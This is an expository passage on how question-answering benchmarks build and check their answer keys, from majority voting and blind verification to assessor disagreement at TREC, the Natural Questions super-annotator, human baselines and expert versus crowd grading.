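Majority voting works well when workers are usually right and make independent mistakes, but adding workers makes the result less accurate on questions where most people believe something false. If 30 percent of workers know the right answer and the rest share one misconception, a majority vote of three workers will be right 21.6 percent of the time, and a vote of five only 16.3 percent. Discarding questions without a clear majority does not help, because a common misconception produces a clear majority. Majority voting was still the most common way of combining labels in the survey by Klie and colleagues. Only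 two of the surveyed papers used the Dawid-Skene method, which gives more weight to reliable annotators.

A second worker can verify an answer by judging it or by answering the question without seeing the first answer. A worker who sees the first answer only has to decide whether it looks acceptable, and so may approve a plausible error. Answering blind is a stricter check, because a wrong answer passes only if the second worker gives the same one, for example by misreading an ambiguous question in the same way.

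Some teams also inspect a sample of the finished data. In the survey by Klie and colleagues, 18 percent of papers with human annotation reported an error rate. The mean reported rate was 8.27 percent and the median was 6 percent. The median sample was 200 items. If 12 of 200 sampled items are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 10 percent.

Inspectors can miss errors too. TACRED's developers inspected 300 items from the dataset, which covers relations between people, organizations and places, and estimated that 6.7 percent were wrong. A later team re-checked the entire dataset and found that 23.9 percent were wrong. Chance can't explain such a large gap, although Klie and colleagues cite it as a warning about small samples. At the later team's rate, a random sample of 300 would contain about 72 errors, and the developers found about 20. Either the developers missed most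 of the errors or the later team applied a stricter standard.

### A randomized trial of four ways to write questions

Nangia and colleagues compared several safeguards by randomly assigning crowdworkers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions. Every worker read short passages and wrote two four-option questions about each.

The baseline group received only the writing instructions. The justification group also had to explain, in one to three sentences, how to find each answer and what made the question difficult.

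The other two groups took a tutorial and then went through three practice rounds. After each round, graders scored each question on whether it was answerable, how closely someone would need to read the passage, how creative it was and whether the wrong options were tempting. Workers received feedback, and the top 80 percent went on to the next round. In the expert-feedback group, three researchers graded every round. In the crowd-feedback group, researchers graded the first round and promoted the best 20 percent of workers, who graded the later rounds. Of the 150 workers who completed the tutorial, 20 percent reached the final writing round.

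Each group produced about 1,500 questions. Other crowdworkers then answered them, with an extra option for questions that were invalid or had no answer. Most questions received two such answers, and the key was the majority of those two and the writer's own choice. For 500 questions per group, Nangia and colleagues collected ten answers. They used four of these, plus the writer's, to set the key and the majority of the other six to measure human accuracy. They also tested two language models of the time, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA. The accuracies below come from the questions with ten answers:

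| Measure | Baseline | Justification | Crowd feedback | Expert feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per question | $1.75 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $3.76 |
| Discarded in validation | 4.2% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Agreement (alpha) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Human accuracy | 95.9% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| RoBERTa accuracy | 87.2% | 86.7% | 83.5% | 80.6% |
| UnifiedQA accuracy | 92.5% | 90.9% | 90.5% | 89.8% |
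| Human accuracy, unanimous questions | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| RoBERTa accuracy, unanimous questions | 92.1% | 93.2% | 88.9% | 85.4% |
| UnifiedQA accuracy, unanimous questions | 96.2% | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.5% |

Expert feedback produced the hardest questions. On those with unanimous labels, people beat RoBERTa by 13.9 points, compared with 7.0 points in the baseline group. Their answers were also harder to guess. A version of RoBERTa given the passage and the options but not the question chose correctly 52.0 percent of the time, compared with 69.9 percent for the baseline group.

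Crowd feedback cost more than expert feedback and was less effective. Crowd graders agreed much less than experts (an alpha of 0.33 versus 0.65), and difficulty rose most after the one round that experts graded. Asking for justifications had little effect. In a sample of 100 justifications, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were trivial, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question".

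The trial measured difficulty, and it provides little evidence that the keys were accurate. Expert feedback did not reduce the share of questions discarded in validation, and it left more keys in doubt. Among keys with ten answers, 42 percent lacked unanimous support, compared with 29 percent in the baseline group. Some dissenters had probably misread a difficult passage, but the trial can't distinguish their mistakes from wrong keys.

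The voting rule for most questions was fairly permissive, because a writer's wrong answer stayed in the answer key if either of the two validators also chose it. If each validator had a 20 percent chance of choosing the same wrong option, 36 percent of the writers' wrong answers would have stayed in the key.

### Combining different answer spans

Majority voting is harder to apply when workers highlight text, because their answers may overlap without matching. In NewsQA, an average of 2.73 workers answered each question, and at least two agreed on 56.8 percent of questions. A second group then saw the competing answers and voted, which settled another 37.8 percent. Workers did not reach a consensus on the remaining 5.3 percent.

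Voting can put a wrong answer in the key. One NewsQA question about reactions to the judge Sonia Sotomayor was "What did the GOP leaders say?" One worker highlighted the statement that Newt Gingrich had called Sotomayor a racist, and another highlighted a senator's demand for more than an explanation. Both answers were partly correct, but neither got a vote. Two of the three validators chose a third span, a complaint of discrimination over a promotion test, which in the article comes from a group of firefighters. Zhu and colleagues use the example to illustrate how voting resolves disagreements, and their automatic method also ranks the firefighters' complaint first.

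Their method is meant to replace the second group of workers. It converts each span, in the context of its article, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and favors spans that are similar to the other workers' answers. It also gives more weight to answers that a question-answering model finds likely and that a second model judges to be supported by the article. Zhu and colleagues trained both models on questions where the first workers had agreed, then tested the method on 2,273 questions that only the second group's vote had settled:

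| Method | Top choice matches the vote |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 47.8% |
| Similarity between answers, ignoring the article | 48.3% |
| Similarity between answers in context | 58.5% |
| The two models' judgments, without similarity | 61.3% |
| Similarity in context plus both models | 63.0% |

Even the best version disagreed with the vote on more than a third of the disputed questions. Some of those disagreements may be the voters' mistakes, as the firefighter example suggests. The test also counts only one answer per question as correct, so it can penalize the method for choosing a second good one.

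### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI checked SimpleQA's questions with the stricter, blind verification described earlier, along with several other checks. It used ChatGPT to screen drafts for problems such as missing units or answers that could change over time, and sent the flagged ones back for revision. The second trainer had to answer each question and also confirm that it had a single, unchanging answer.

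The third trainer's check of 1,000 questions exposed 28 faults, from which Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 percent of the finished questions are still faulty. Allowing for sampling error, the range is about 1.9 to 4.0 percent, assuming the model grader never accepted a wrong answer.

Independent mistakes by the first two trainers can't account for most of these faults. The third trainer's errors affected only 1.3 percent of the questions, and two trainers who erred independently at that rate would both be wrong on about one question in 6,000. The error rate on unscreened drafts was probably higher, but the faults that Wei and colleagues describe are mostly ones that a second trainer answering blind would not reliably catch. They found ambiguous questions, questions with several correct answers, and reputable sources that contradicted each other, for example on when Richard Nixon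 retired from the Naval Reserve.

SimpleQA Verified is a smaller, corrected version. Haas and colleagues tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's score as they built it. The score is an F1 that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly:

| After this step | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Removing repeated sources and similar questions | 2,664 | 54.4 |
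| Respecting web publishers' restrictions | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balancing topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolving conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolving conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Adding acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Removing questions that all leading models answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Resolving the conflicts and adding the ranges raised the score by 4.4 points, and removing easy questions then lowered it by 2.8. The total score can therefore stay the same even when the answer key has improved.

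The new ranges fix some unreasonable rejections but are sometimes too generous. One question asks for "the exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which the key gives as 2,111,578. The original grader rejected an answer that was 46 visitors too low. The new range accepts answers more than 100,000 off.

### Keeping only questions that models fail

Benchmark makers often select questions that current models can't answer, which raises the share of wrong keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong key. Models fail all 50, because their correct answers don't match the key. They also fail 20 percent of the 950 sound questions, or 190. If the makers keep only the 240 failed questions, 20.8 percent of the benchmark has wrong keys, compared with 5 percent of the drafts.

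More generally, let e be the share of drafts with wrong keys, m the share of those that models fail, and f the share of sound questions that they fail. Then:

share of kept questions with wrong keys = e × m / (e × m + (1 − e) × f)

The problem gets worse as models improve, because they fail fewer of the sound questions. With 5 percent wrong keys in the drafts and m = 1, the results are:

| Sound questions that models fail | Kept questions with wrong keys |
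|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 34.5% |
| 5% | 51.3% |

The effect is weaker when models share some of the annotators' misconceptions. If they give the same wrong answer as the key on a fifth of the wrongly keyed questions, m is 0.8 and the 20.8 percent falls to 17.4 percent.

SimpleQA used a milder filter, under which trainers could keep a question if at least one of four model answers was wrong. This lets through more of the sound questions. If 60 percent of the sound drafts passed, a starting error rate of 5 percent would rise to only about 8 percent. FACTS Parametric and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, also kept only questions that remained challenging for models.

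SimpleQA Verified may show that favoring questions models get wrong also favors faulty questions. When Haas and colleagues removed similar questions and balanced the topics, they favored questions that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. They then removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 11.9 percent, because of ambiguity or conflicting sources. Wei and colleagues had found faults in 2.8 percent of a random sample of SimpleQA questions. The comparison is rough, because a question with conflicting sources can still have a correct answer key.

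Verification can offset much of the effect. If checkers catch 80 percent of the wrong keys and approve every correct one, 200 of the 240 questions in the example remain, and 10 of those (5 percent) have wrong keys. Checking all 1,000 drafts before the filter would give the same result but take about four times the work.

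## What repeated judgments of the same questions show

Verification during question writing usually adds one or two opinions to the original answer. Two other projects collected more opinions on the same items, which let them measure how much a score depends on who judges the answers. At TREC-8, the 1999 contest that included the Bastille question, three people judged every response. For Natural Questions, released in 2019, 25 people looked for answers to the same questions.

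### TREC-8: three assessors for every response

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the contest. Each system searched a large collection of newspaper articles and returned a ranked list of up to five short pieces of text per question. For each question, it earned 1 point if the first piece contained a correct answer, 1/2 point if the second piece was the first to contain one, 1/3 point if the third was, and so on. The score of a run, meaning one system's complete set of responses, was the average over all questions.

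In *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track Evaluation*, Voorhees and Tice (1999) had three trained assessors judge every answer string independently. The analysis covered 198 scored questions and 41 runs. The assessors disagreed on only 6 percent of the strings, but the sets of strings they accepted had an overlap of just 0.641. Overlap is the number of strings all three accepted divided by the number at least one accepted.

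Both figures are true because most strings were plainly wrong. In a batch of 1,000 strings with these proportions, all three assessors would reject 833 and accept 107, and they would split on the other 60. Those 60 are 6 percent of the batch but 36 percent of the 167 strings that at least one assessor accepted. The overlap is more informative for strong systems, which give few plainly wrong answers.

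The choice of assessor changed the scores considerably. The best run scored anywhere from 0.564 to 0.676 for the same responses. Suppose a run's first string for the Bastille question contained only "1789" and its second contained the full date. An assessor who accepts the year alone gives the run 1 point, and one who requires the full date gives it 1/2.

The order of the systems hardly changed. Researchers usually compare two rankings with Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. For TREC-8, *Evaluating the Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2003) reports a mean correlation of 0.956 with the ranking from the adjudicated judgments. The 41 runs form 820 pairs, so about 18 pairs switched places on average.

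One reason for this stability is that a strict assessor is strict with every system. If an assessor rejects 15 percent of each system's correct answers, systems that answer 60 and 50 percent of questions correctly score 51 and 42.5 percent and stay in the same order. Unusual judgments on individual questions also partly cancel out over 198 questions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a case study outside question answering, likewise attributes much of the disagreement among annotators to lasting differences in how strict they are.

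### Should assessors be made to agree?

Voorhees and Tice (2000) considered these differences of opinion legitimate, even for short factual questions, and argued that evaluations should accommodate them because the technology's eventual users will differ in the same way. For example, one person who asks about the Bastille may want the year while another wants the day. NIST could have raised agreement by imposing a rule about dates, but the scores would then have measured how well systems followed that rule rather than how many users they would satisfy.

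This argument is convincing for differences in how much detail people want, but it does not apply to factual mistakes, since an assessor who has the wrong date in mind does not represent a legitimate need. It also supports comparisons between systems more than the scores themselves, because a score of 0.60 from one panel may reflect better answers than 0.65 from another.

Even when assessors disagree in this way, a system may still be able to score 100 percent. Every assessor accepted the full date on the Bastille question, so a system that gave it would get full credit from all of them. A correct system is certain to lose points only when no single answer would satisfy every assessor.

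### A stricter contest in 2002

TREC-8's scoring was lenient because a string could include extra text around the answer. In 2002, TREC asked for one exact answer per question, so a system could also lose credit for including too much. When judging answers to a question about who Tom Cruise was married to, some assessors rejected "Kidman" as inexact, and some rejected "actress Nicole Kidman".

Voorhees repeated the three-assessor test on this contest's 15,948 responses. Assessors labeled each response right, wrong, inexact, or unsupported by the article it came from. They disagreed on 11.8 percent of all responses, and on about half of those that at least one assessor did not label wrong. About a third of the disagreements were between "right" and "inexact".

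Only "right" earned credit, so some of these disagreements did not affect scores. Voorhees's counts imply that the assessors split over whether to give credit on 1,349 responses, or 8.5 percent. They also imply that all three assessors chose "right" for at most 58 percent of the responses that at least one of them labeled right.

Rankings were slightly less stable than in TREC-8. The average correlation was 0.945 when systems were ranked by the number of correct answers and 0.930 when they were ranked by the official score. For the official score, each system listed its 500 answers from most to least confident, and mistakes near the top lowered the score most. Changing the judgment of a system's first answer changed its official score by about 0.014 and its fraction of correct answers by 0.002.

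Using a single assessor's judgments mostly changed the order of runs with similar scores. Together, the three single-assessor rankings reversed 177 pairs of runs relative to the adjudicated ranking. Only four of those pairs differed by 0.05 or more in official score, and none by 0.07 or more. Voorhees also estimated that a different set of 500 questions would reverse the order of two runs 0.05 apart about 8 percent of the time, and that the rate fell below 5 percent only when the difference reached 0.07. Disagreement among assessors therefore mainly affected the order of runs whose scores were already too close to rank reliably.

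### Rankings of systems that are close together

TREC organizers have in practice treated correlations above 0.9 as acceptable, but Voorhees points out that no value can guarantee a sound evaluation, because the correlation depends on which runs are compared. A change of assessor will often reorder ten systems that score within one point of each other, while ten systems spaced 5 points apart will usually keep their order. Kendall's correlation is still the standard measure in this field, and the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) uses it to compare automatic with manual assessment.

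For *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that serve groups, three annotators each made 1,152 judgments on the same responses from three systems. On average, two annotators agreed 86.3 percent of the time on whether a response passed, and all three ranked the systems in the same order. Agreement on the ranking was fairly easy to reach, because there were only three systems and one declined to answer 25 of its 60 questions.

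*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had experts compare long answers from six systems, several of which were similar in quality. Agreement was substantially higher when the analysis included only three systems, one strong, one middling and one weak. Agreement therefore depends partly on how much the systems differ in quality, and a benchmark's annotators can appear poor just because the systems have become hard to tell apart.

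The stability of rankings also depends on how researchers combine the judgments. *STABLEVAL* (2026) examined MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, using 6,710 judgments of 960 responses from six systems. About seven people judged each response, and they were unanimous on only 16.6 percent of the responses. When the researchers repeatedly drew subsets of the annotators, majority voting gave the least stable rankings. The Dawid-Skene method, which weights annotators by their estimated reliability, gave more stable rankings.

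Disagreement is lower for short factual answers but still depends on the questions. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), two of the authors judged one model's answers and agreed with a kappa of 0.88 on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and 0.75 on ambiguous questions from AmbigQA.

### Natural Questions: 25 people look for the answer

TREC's assessors judged particular strings, and a new system may return strings that nobody has judged. *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) discusses this practical drawback. Most later benchmarks avoid it by collecting the answer key in advance, which moves the disagreement from the grading into the key.

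*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) paired real Google queries of at least eight words with Wikipedia pages from the search results. About 50 annotators spent an average of 80 seconds on each item. Each annotator first decided whether the question was a clear request for a fact. If it was, the annotator looked for a long answer, usually a paragraph, and then for a short answer within it, such as a name. Annotators could also mark that the page had no answer, and they found a long answer for only 49 percent of questions. The 307,373 training questions have one label each, while the 7,842 test questions have five.

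To check the labels, Kwiatkowski and colleagues took a random sample of 139 long answers and gave them to four experts, who were the paper's first four authors and had written the annotation guidelines. The experts judged each answer separately, then met to settle their disagreements. They repeated the process for short answers:

| Experts' consensus | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
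| Correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

An answer was "debatable" if it would satisfy one reasonable person while another could reasonably doubt it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues count these answers as essentially correct. With a sample of 139, the true share of wrong long answers could plausibly be between about 6 and 16 percent. The review covered only answers that annotators had given, so it did not measure how often they missed an answer that was on the page.

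These error rates apply to single labels. To study how annotators differ, Kwiatkowski and colleagues obtained 24 more labels for each sampled question. When at least 40 percent of annotators had found a long answer, the experts accepted the original annotator's answer 93 percent of the time. When fewer than 40 percent had found one, the experts rejected about 35 percent of the original answers. Many debatable answers came from questions where annotators disagreed about whether the page had an answer.

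Annotators also chose different correct answers. For a question about what light-bulb filaments are made of, they marked seven different passages that mention tungsten as the long answer. For the short answer to a question about where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, six people marked "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four "lungs". Six others marked more precise phrases about the pulmonary arteries, and five found no adequate short answer. On average, the most popular long answer to a question accounted for 83 percent of the long answers people gave, while the most popular short answer accounted for 64 percent of the short answers.

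### The two-of-five rule

Natural Questions scores a system against labels from five annotators. If at least two of them found an answer, the system must match at least one of their answers. Otherwise, it must reply that the page has no answer.

This rule tolerates some disagreement, but it can still penalize a correct system. Suppose the key for the blood question is five of the 25 labels, drawn at random. It would include "to the lungs" about 78 percent of the time and "lungs" about 62 percent of the time. A system that correctly answers "lungs" would therefore lose the point in about 38 percent of draws.

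A single annotator scores lower under this rule than a system that can predict what annotators usually do. Suppose 40 percent of annotators would mark one passage on a page and the other 60 percent would mark no answer. At least two of five annotators will mark the passage 66.3 percent of the time, so a system that always gives it scores 66.3 percent. "No answer" is correct the other 33.7 percent of the time, so a randomly chosen annotator has an expected score of 0.40 × 66.3 + 0.60 × 33.7, or 46.7 percent. Kwiatkowski and colleagues calculate that when the only choices are one passage and no answer, a system should give the passage whenever more than about 31 percent of annotators would.

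The best possible score on this page is 66.3 percent rather than 100, because the answer key depends on which five people supply it.

### The super-annotator

To estimate the best attainable score on real questions, Kwiatkowski and colleagues combined many annotators into one imaginary "super-annotator". For each question with 25 labels, they took these steps:

1. They set aside five labels as the answer key.
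2. They counted how many of the other 20 annotators had found an answer. If fewer than eight had, the super-annotator replied "no answer".
3. Otherwise, the super-annotator gave the answer that the 20 had chosen most often.
4. They scored this reply against the five labels with the two-of-five rule.

They scored a single annotator against five labels in the same way. Precision in this table is the share of a system's answers that earn credit, recall is the share of answerable questions on which it earns credit, and F1 combines the two:

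| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, single annotator | 80.4 | 67.6 | 73.4 |
| Long answers, super-annotator | 90.0 | 84.6 | 87.2 |
| Short answers, single annotator | 63.4 | 52.6 | 57.5 |
| Short answers, super-annotator | 79.1 | 72.6 | 75.7 |

The super-annotator outscored a typical annotator by 13.8 points on long answers and 18.2 points on short ones. A system that scored 80 on long answers would therefore beat a typical annotator and still have room to improve. A system trained on hundreds of thousands of labels can learn which answers most people choose, which is also how models beat their annotators in the simulations by Richie and colleagues. The best system in the paper scored only about 55 on long answers, and a different system had the best score on short ones, about 35.

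Kwiatkowski and colleagues treat the super-annotator's score as an effective upper bound for a trained system. This assumes that no system can predict the five labels better than 20 people from the same pool can. That is a reasonable working assumption, but the score isn't a mathematical limit, because 20 labels only roughly show what the whole pool would choose, and a different rule for combining them might score higher.

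The bound also assumes that popular answers deserve credit. If most annotators overlook an answer on the page, a system that finds it loses a point, while the super-annotator gains one for overlooking it too. On the tungsten question, for example, a system might lose credit for marking a sound passage that none of the five annotators had picked. The super-annotator's score of 87.2 therefore estimates how well a system can do by predicting annotators, and a system that always answers correctly could score lower.

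### HotpotQA's more generous bound

*HotpotQA* (2018) introduced a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. Systems must give the answer and identify the sentences that support it. To measure human performance, the researchers had at least three more crowdworkers answer each of 1,000 questions. They treated the original worker's answer as the human response and compared it with the closest of the new answers.

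They then computed an "upper bound" by scoring each worker's answer against all the others and keeping the best result for each question. Answer F1 rose from 91.40 to 98.77, and the share of questions with an exact match on both the answer and the supporting sentences rose from 52.30 to 84.60 percent.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues object that this method chooses the most favorable split of the annotations for each question. The resulting references are not typical of the labels in HotpotQA's test set, so it is unclear whether any system could reach the bound. They recommend keeping the answer key as it is and estimating the expected score over the annotations, as they did with the super-annotator.

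The difference can be large. Suppose each worker has a 50 percent chance of giving the standard answer and otherwise gives an answer that nobody else gives. Among four workers, at least two will give the standard answer 68.8 percent of the time, so the HotpotQA method gives a bound of 68.8 percent. But if the answer key is one worker's answer, a system that always gives the standard answer matches it only 50 percent of the time.

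The objection is sound, and HotpotQA's numbers support it. The bound rose most for exact matches on both the answer and the supporting sentences, where workers had the most ways to differ. The high bound shows that some pair of workers usually agreed, but it is little evidence of whether the answer key contains the answer they agreed on.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) similarly had three graduate students each answer the same 100 questions. Their average exact-match score was 80.67 percent, but the paper's "upper bound", which takes the best of the three results on each question, was 91.00 percent. To reach 91.00 percent by choosing among the students' answers, a person would have to know which answers matched the key.

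The other nine questions, which all three students missed, are arguably more informative. If the students' misses had been independent and equally likely on every question, fewer than one question in 100 would have been missed by all three. The nine questions may have been hard, exact match may have rejected valid wordings, or the key may have been wrong, so questions that every capable person misses are good candidates for an audit.

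### Weak human baselines and "superhuman" scores

The same benchmark can have a human score of 73.4 or 87.2, depending on whether researchers test one person or combine the answers of 20. Declerck and colleagues argue that many claims of "superhuman" performance rest on human scores that are too low. They examined SQuAD and SuperGLUE. The latter has ten language tasks, and the best systems had beaten the human baseline on six of them.

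On most SuperGLUE tasks, people and systems answered different sets of questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the human score of 89.0 percent came from 100 questions, while systems answered all 3,245. With so small a sample, people's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 81 to 94 percent. The best of the five leading systems that Declerck and colleagues list scored 92.4 percent, so its lead over people could be due to chance.

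Pay also varied, with crowdworkers earning an average of $3.60 an hour on one reading task and $23.75 on others. Some human scores were based on a majority vote, while others were averages of individual scores.

Faulty answer keys can lower people's scores more than systems' scores. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key's answer is that washing your hair with it is bad. In MultiRC, another reading test in SuperGLUE, the key accepts "Mass of the object" and rejects "The object's mass" as answers to the same question. A careful reader loses points on such items, while a system trained on similar data may have learned the labelers' habits and can match the key even where it is wrong.

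Declerck and colleagues also cite Nangia and Bowman's 2019 study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. When Nangia and Bowman kept only items on which five annotators agreed, human scores rose relative to the systems' scores by more than 3 points on average. On some tasks, the systems scored lower on these items than on the full test, which suggests that they had learned quirks of the items on which annotators disagreed.

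This criticism weakens the claim that systems had surpassed people, but it does not show that people were better. Declerck and colleagues acknowledge that settling the question would require new tests under fair conditions. Such tests were still uncommon two years later. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 113 human baselines and found shortcomings in how researchers had obtained them.

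In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing conditions matter for questions about images. They first reviewed 101 reports on image-question benchmarks. About half gave no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for its human annotators. They then tested 153 people on 960 questions from ten benchmarks. In the main study, every question had two answer options, so that guessing would succeed equally often on all of them.

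People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question were right 66.9 percent of the time. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked were right 81.0 percent of the time. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 scored higher than the first group and six scored higher than the second. Whether a model appears to be better than people can therefore depend on the viewing conditions, which most of the reports left out.

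A model could score above even the 81.0 percent, because each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong under the easier conditions. For the stronger models, about three quarters of these questions came from three benchmarks, including V*, which tests small details in large images. People scored 60.6 percent on the V* questions, while the benchmark's original report gives a human score of 98.95 percent. Some details may have been too small for Kang and colleagues' participants to see, because they viewed the images at a fixed size and could not zoom in. The study also used a sample of the questions and changed their format, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

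## Expert and crowd graders compared on the same answers

Many comparisons of expert and crowd graders favor the experts by design, because researchers treat the expert's verdict as the truth and count every disagreement as a crowd error. A fairer test would use answers whose faults are known in advance, or have a third party settle the disagreements.

Claiming expertise also doesn't always mean being more accurate. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers on Prolific, a recruitment site, who claimed expertise in the English language were right 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.0 percent for other crowdworkers. Local students with expertise in English, their second language, were right 80.8 percent of the time.

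### Who notices factual errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in the answers, so they knew which answers were wrong without relying on a grader. They had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the factual errors and the quality of the English, and then checked and edited the results. One faulty answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a blend of flute-playing and yoga.

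The graders saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. A pool of 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, all with more than 5,000 completed assignments, judged 5,280 pairs. Twenty experts judged 200 of the same pairs. The experts needed at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but did not have to specialize in the subject of the question.

Nobody settled disputes. Wu and Aji instead turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which every competitor starts at the same level (here 1,000) and gains points by winning. If one type of answer leads another by d points, its expected share of wins, with ties counted as half, is

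1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

These are some of the overall ratings:

| Type of answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

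Among the longer answers, the ratings imply that experts would prefer a correct answer to one with several major errors 83 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers even rated the longer answers with major errors above the correct short ones.

Crowd graders did not do much better when asked about accuracy directly. Wu and Aji collected separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, the crowd's verdicts gave short answers with several major errors an Elo rating of 955 and correct short answers a rating of 963. An 8-point lead means the correct answer would win only 51 percent of the time.

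The experts missed errors too. Their ratings imply that they would prefer a correct longer answer to one with a single minor error only 54 percent of the time. The minor errors were mainly invented names and wrong numbers, and a name or a number is often the whole answer in a benchmark of short factual questions.

Wu and Aji advise against using crowdworkers for this kind of evaluation. Their results are good evidence against relying on untrained people to notice factual errors unaided, but weaker evidence about benchmark grading, where the grader usually has an answer key. Some of the gap between experts and crowdworkers may reflect effort rather than ability, because the experts spent about two minutes on each pair, while the crowdworkers only had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so small differences in their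 ratings are unreliable.

Experts may also pay attention to different things than crowd graders do. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 people with at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in one of seven fields, such as biology, law or history, to compare 140 pairs of paragraph-length answers and explain each choice. One expert rejected an answer about blood clots because it wrongly implied that blood thinners break clots down.

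Xu and colleagues then read 50 of these explanations and 50 that crowdworkers had written for an earlier project, WebGPT. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of theirs, and the crowdworkers in 20. Experts based their choice on completeness in 12 cases and crowdworkers in six. Crowdworkers more often cited conciseness and specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject.

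The comparison by Xu and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that experts judge factuality better than crowd graders. The two groups judged different questions and different systems. The experts had to write explanations, and theirs were about three times as long as the crowd's, so they had more room to mention accuracy along with everything else. Nobody checked whether either group's factual claims were right, so a grader who mentioned accuracy may still have misjudged it.

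### When experts set the standard

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, compared expert, crowd and model labels on the same collection of texts, drawn from datasets on summarization, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrase. Each label records whether a short text is consistent with a source text. A person who checks an answer to a question against a supporting document makes much the same decision.

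The experts were two of the paper's authors. They labeled 222 items on which language models had disagreed with the dataset's original label, without seeing either label, and then discussed their differences. Three crowdworkers labeled each of 400 items:

| Group | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, working separately | 75.7% | 0.486 |
| Experts, after discussion | 93.2% | 0.851 |
| Crowdworkers | 60.5% | 0.074 |

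The experts' items were harder, so the true gap is probably wider than the figures for separate work suggest. The experts' figures after discussion are not comparable with the crowd's, because the crowdworkers had no chance to confer. Of the labels that changed during the discussion, 69.3 percent went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because one expert had spotted a contradiction that the other had missed, so relying on a single expert would have left those mistakes in the data.

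The design favors the experts because their joint decision became the correct answer whenever the models disagreed with the original label. If the models agreed with the label, it stood and nobody re-examined it. Nahum and colleagues also deliberately studied crowd workers with minimal qualifications, requiring 50 approved tasks and a 97 percent approval rate.

When all three crowdworkers called a text consistent, it was inconsistent 37.9 percent of the time according to both the original label and the final one. This result depends less than the others on the opinion of the two authors who served as experts, because the original labels came from earlier projects.

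*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) has a similar design weakness, since the researchers' own judgment was the standard. They reviewed 108 passages that human annotators had marked as containing a particular kind of error or feature, and accepted only 45.3 percent of the annotations. They note that the quality of crowdworkers' annotations varied even after a qualification task. But they accepted a similar share of language models' annotations (49.5 percent), which suggests that the task itself was hard or loosely defined.

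### The case for crowds

Crowdworkers look much better when someone also checks the experts. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) compared crowdworkers with NIST's assessors for the TREC contests on relevance judging, which means deciding whether a web page is useful for a given search request. Five crowdworkers judged each of 4,991 pages from the 2014 contest, at $0.05 per judgment. They also had to copy out two or three sentences that supported their verdict.

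The majority verdict of the five crowd workers matched the NIST assessor's on 79.9 percent of pages. To test whether the assessor was right on the rest, two of the researchers re-judged 200 disputed pages, at first without seeing either verdict, and then agreed on a joint position. They sided against NIST in 48.5 percent of cases. In about half of those, they disagreed strongly with the NIST verdict, and in the rest they thought both verdicts were reasonable.

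After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Kutlu and colleagues estimate that they would side against NIST in 47 percent of all disputes. If the crowd and NIST were right wherever they agreed, NIST would be right on about 91 percent of all pages and the crowd majority on about 89 percent. Treating NIST's judgments as the truth would instead have put the crowd 20 points behind.

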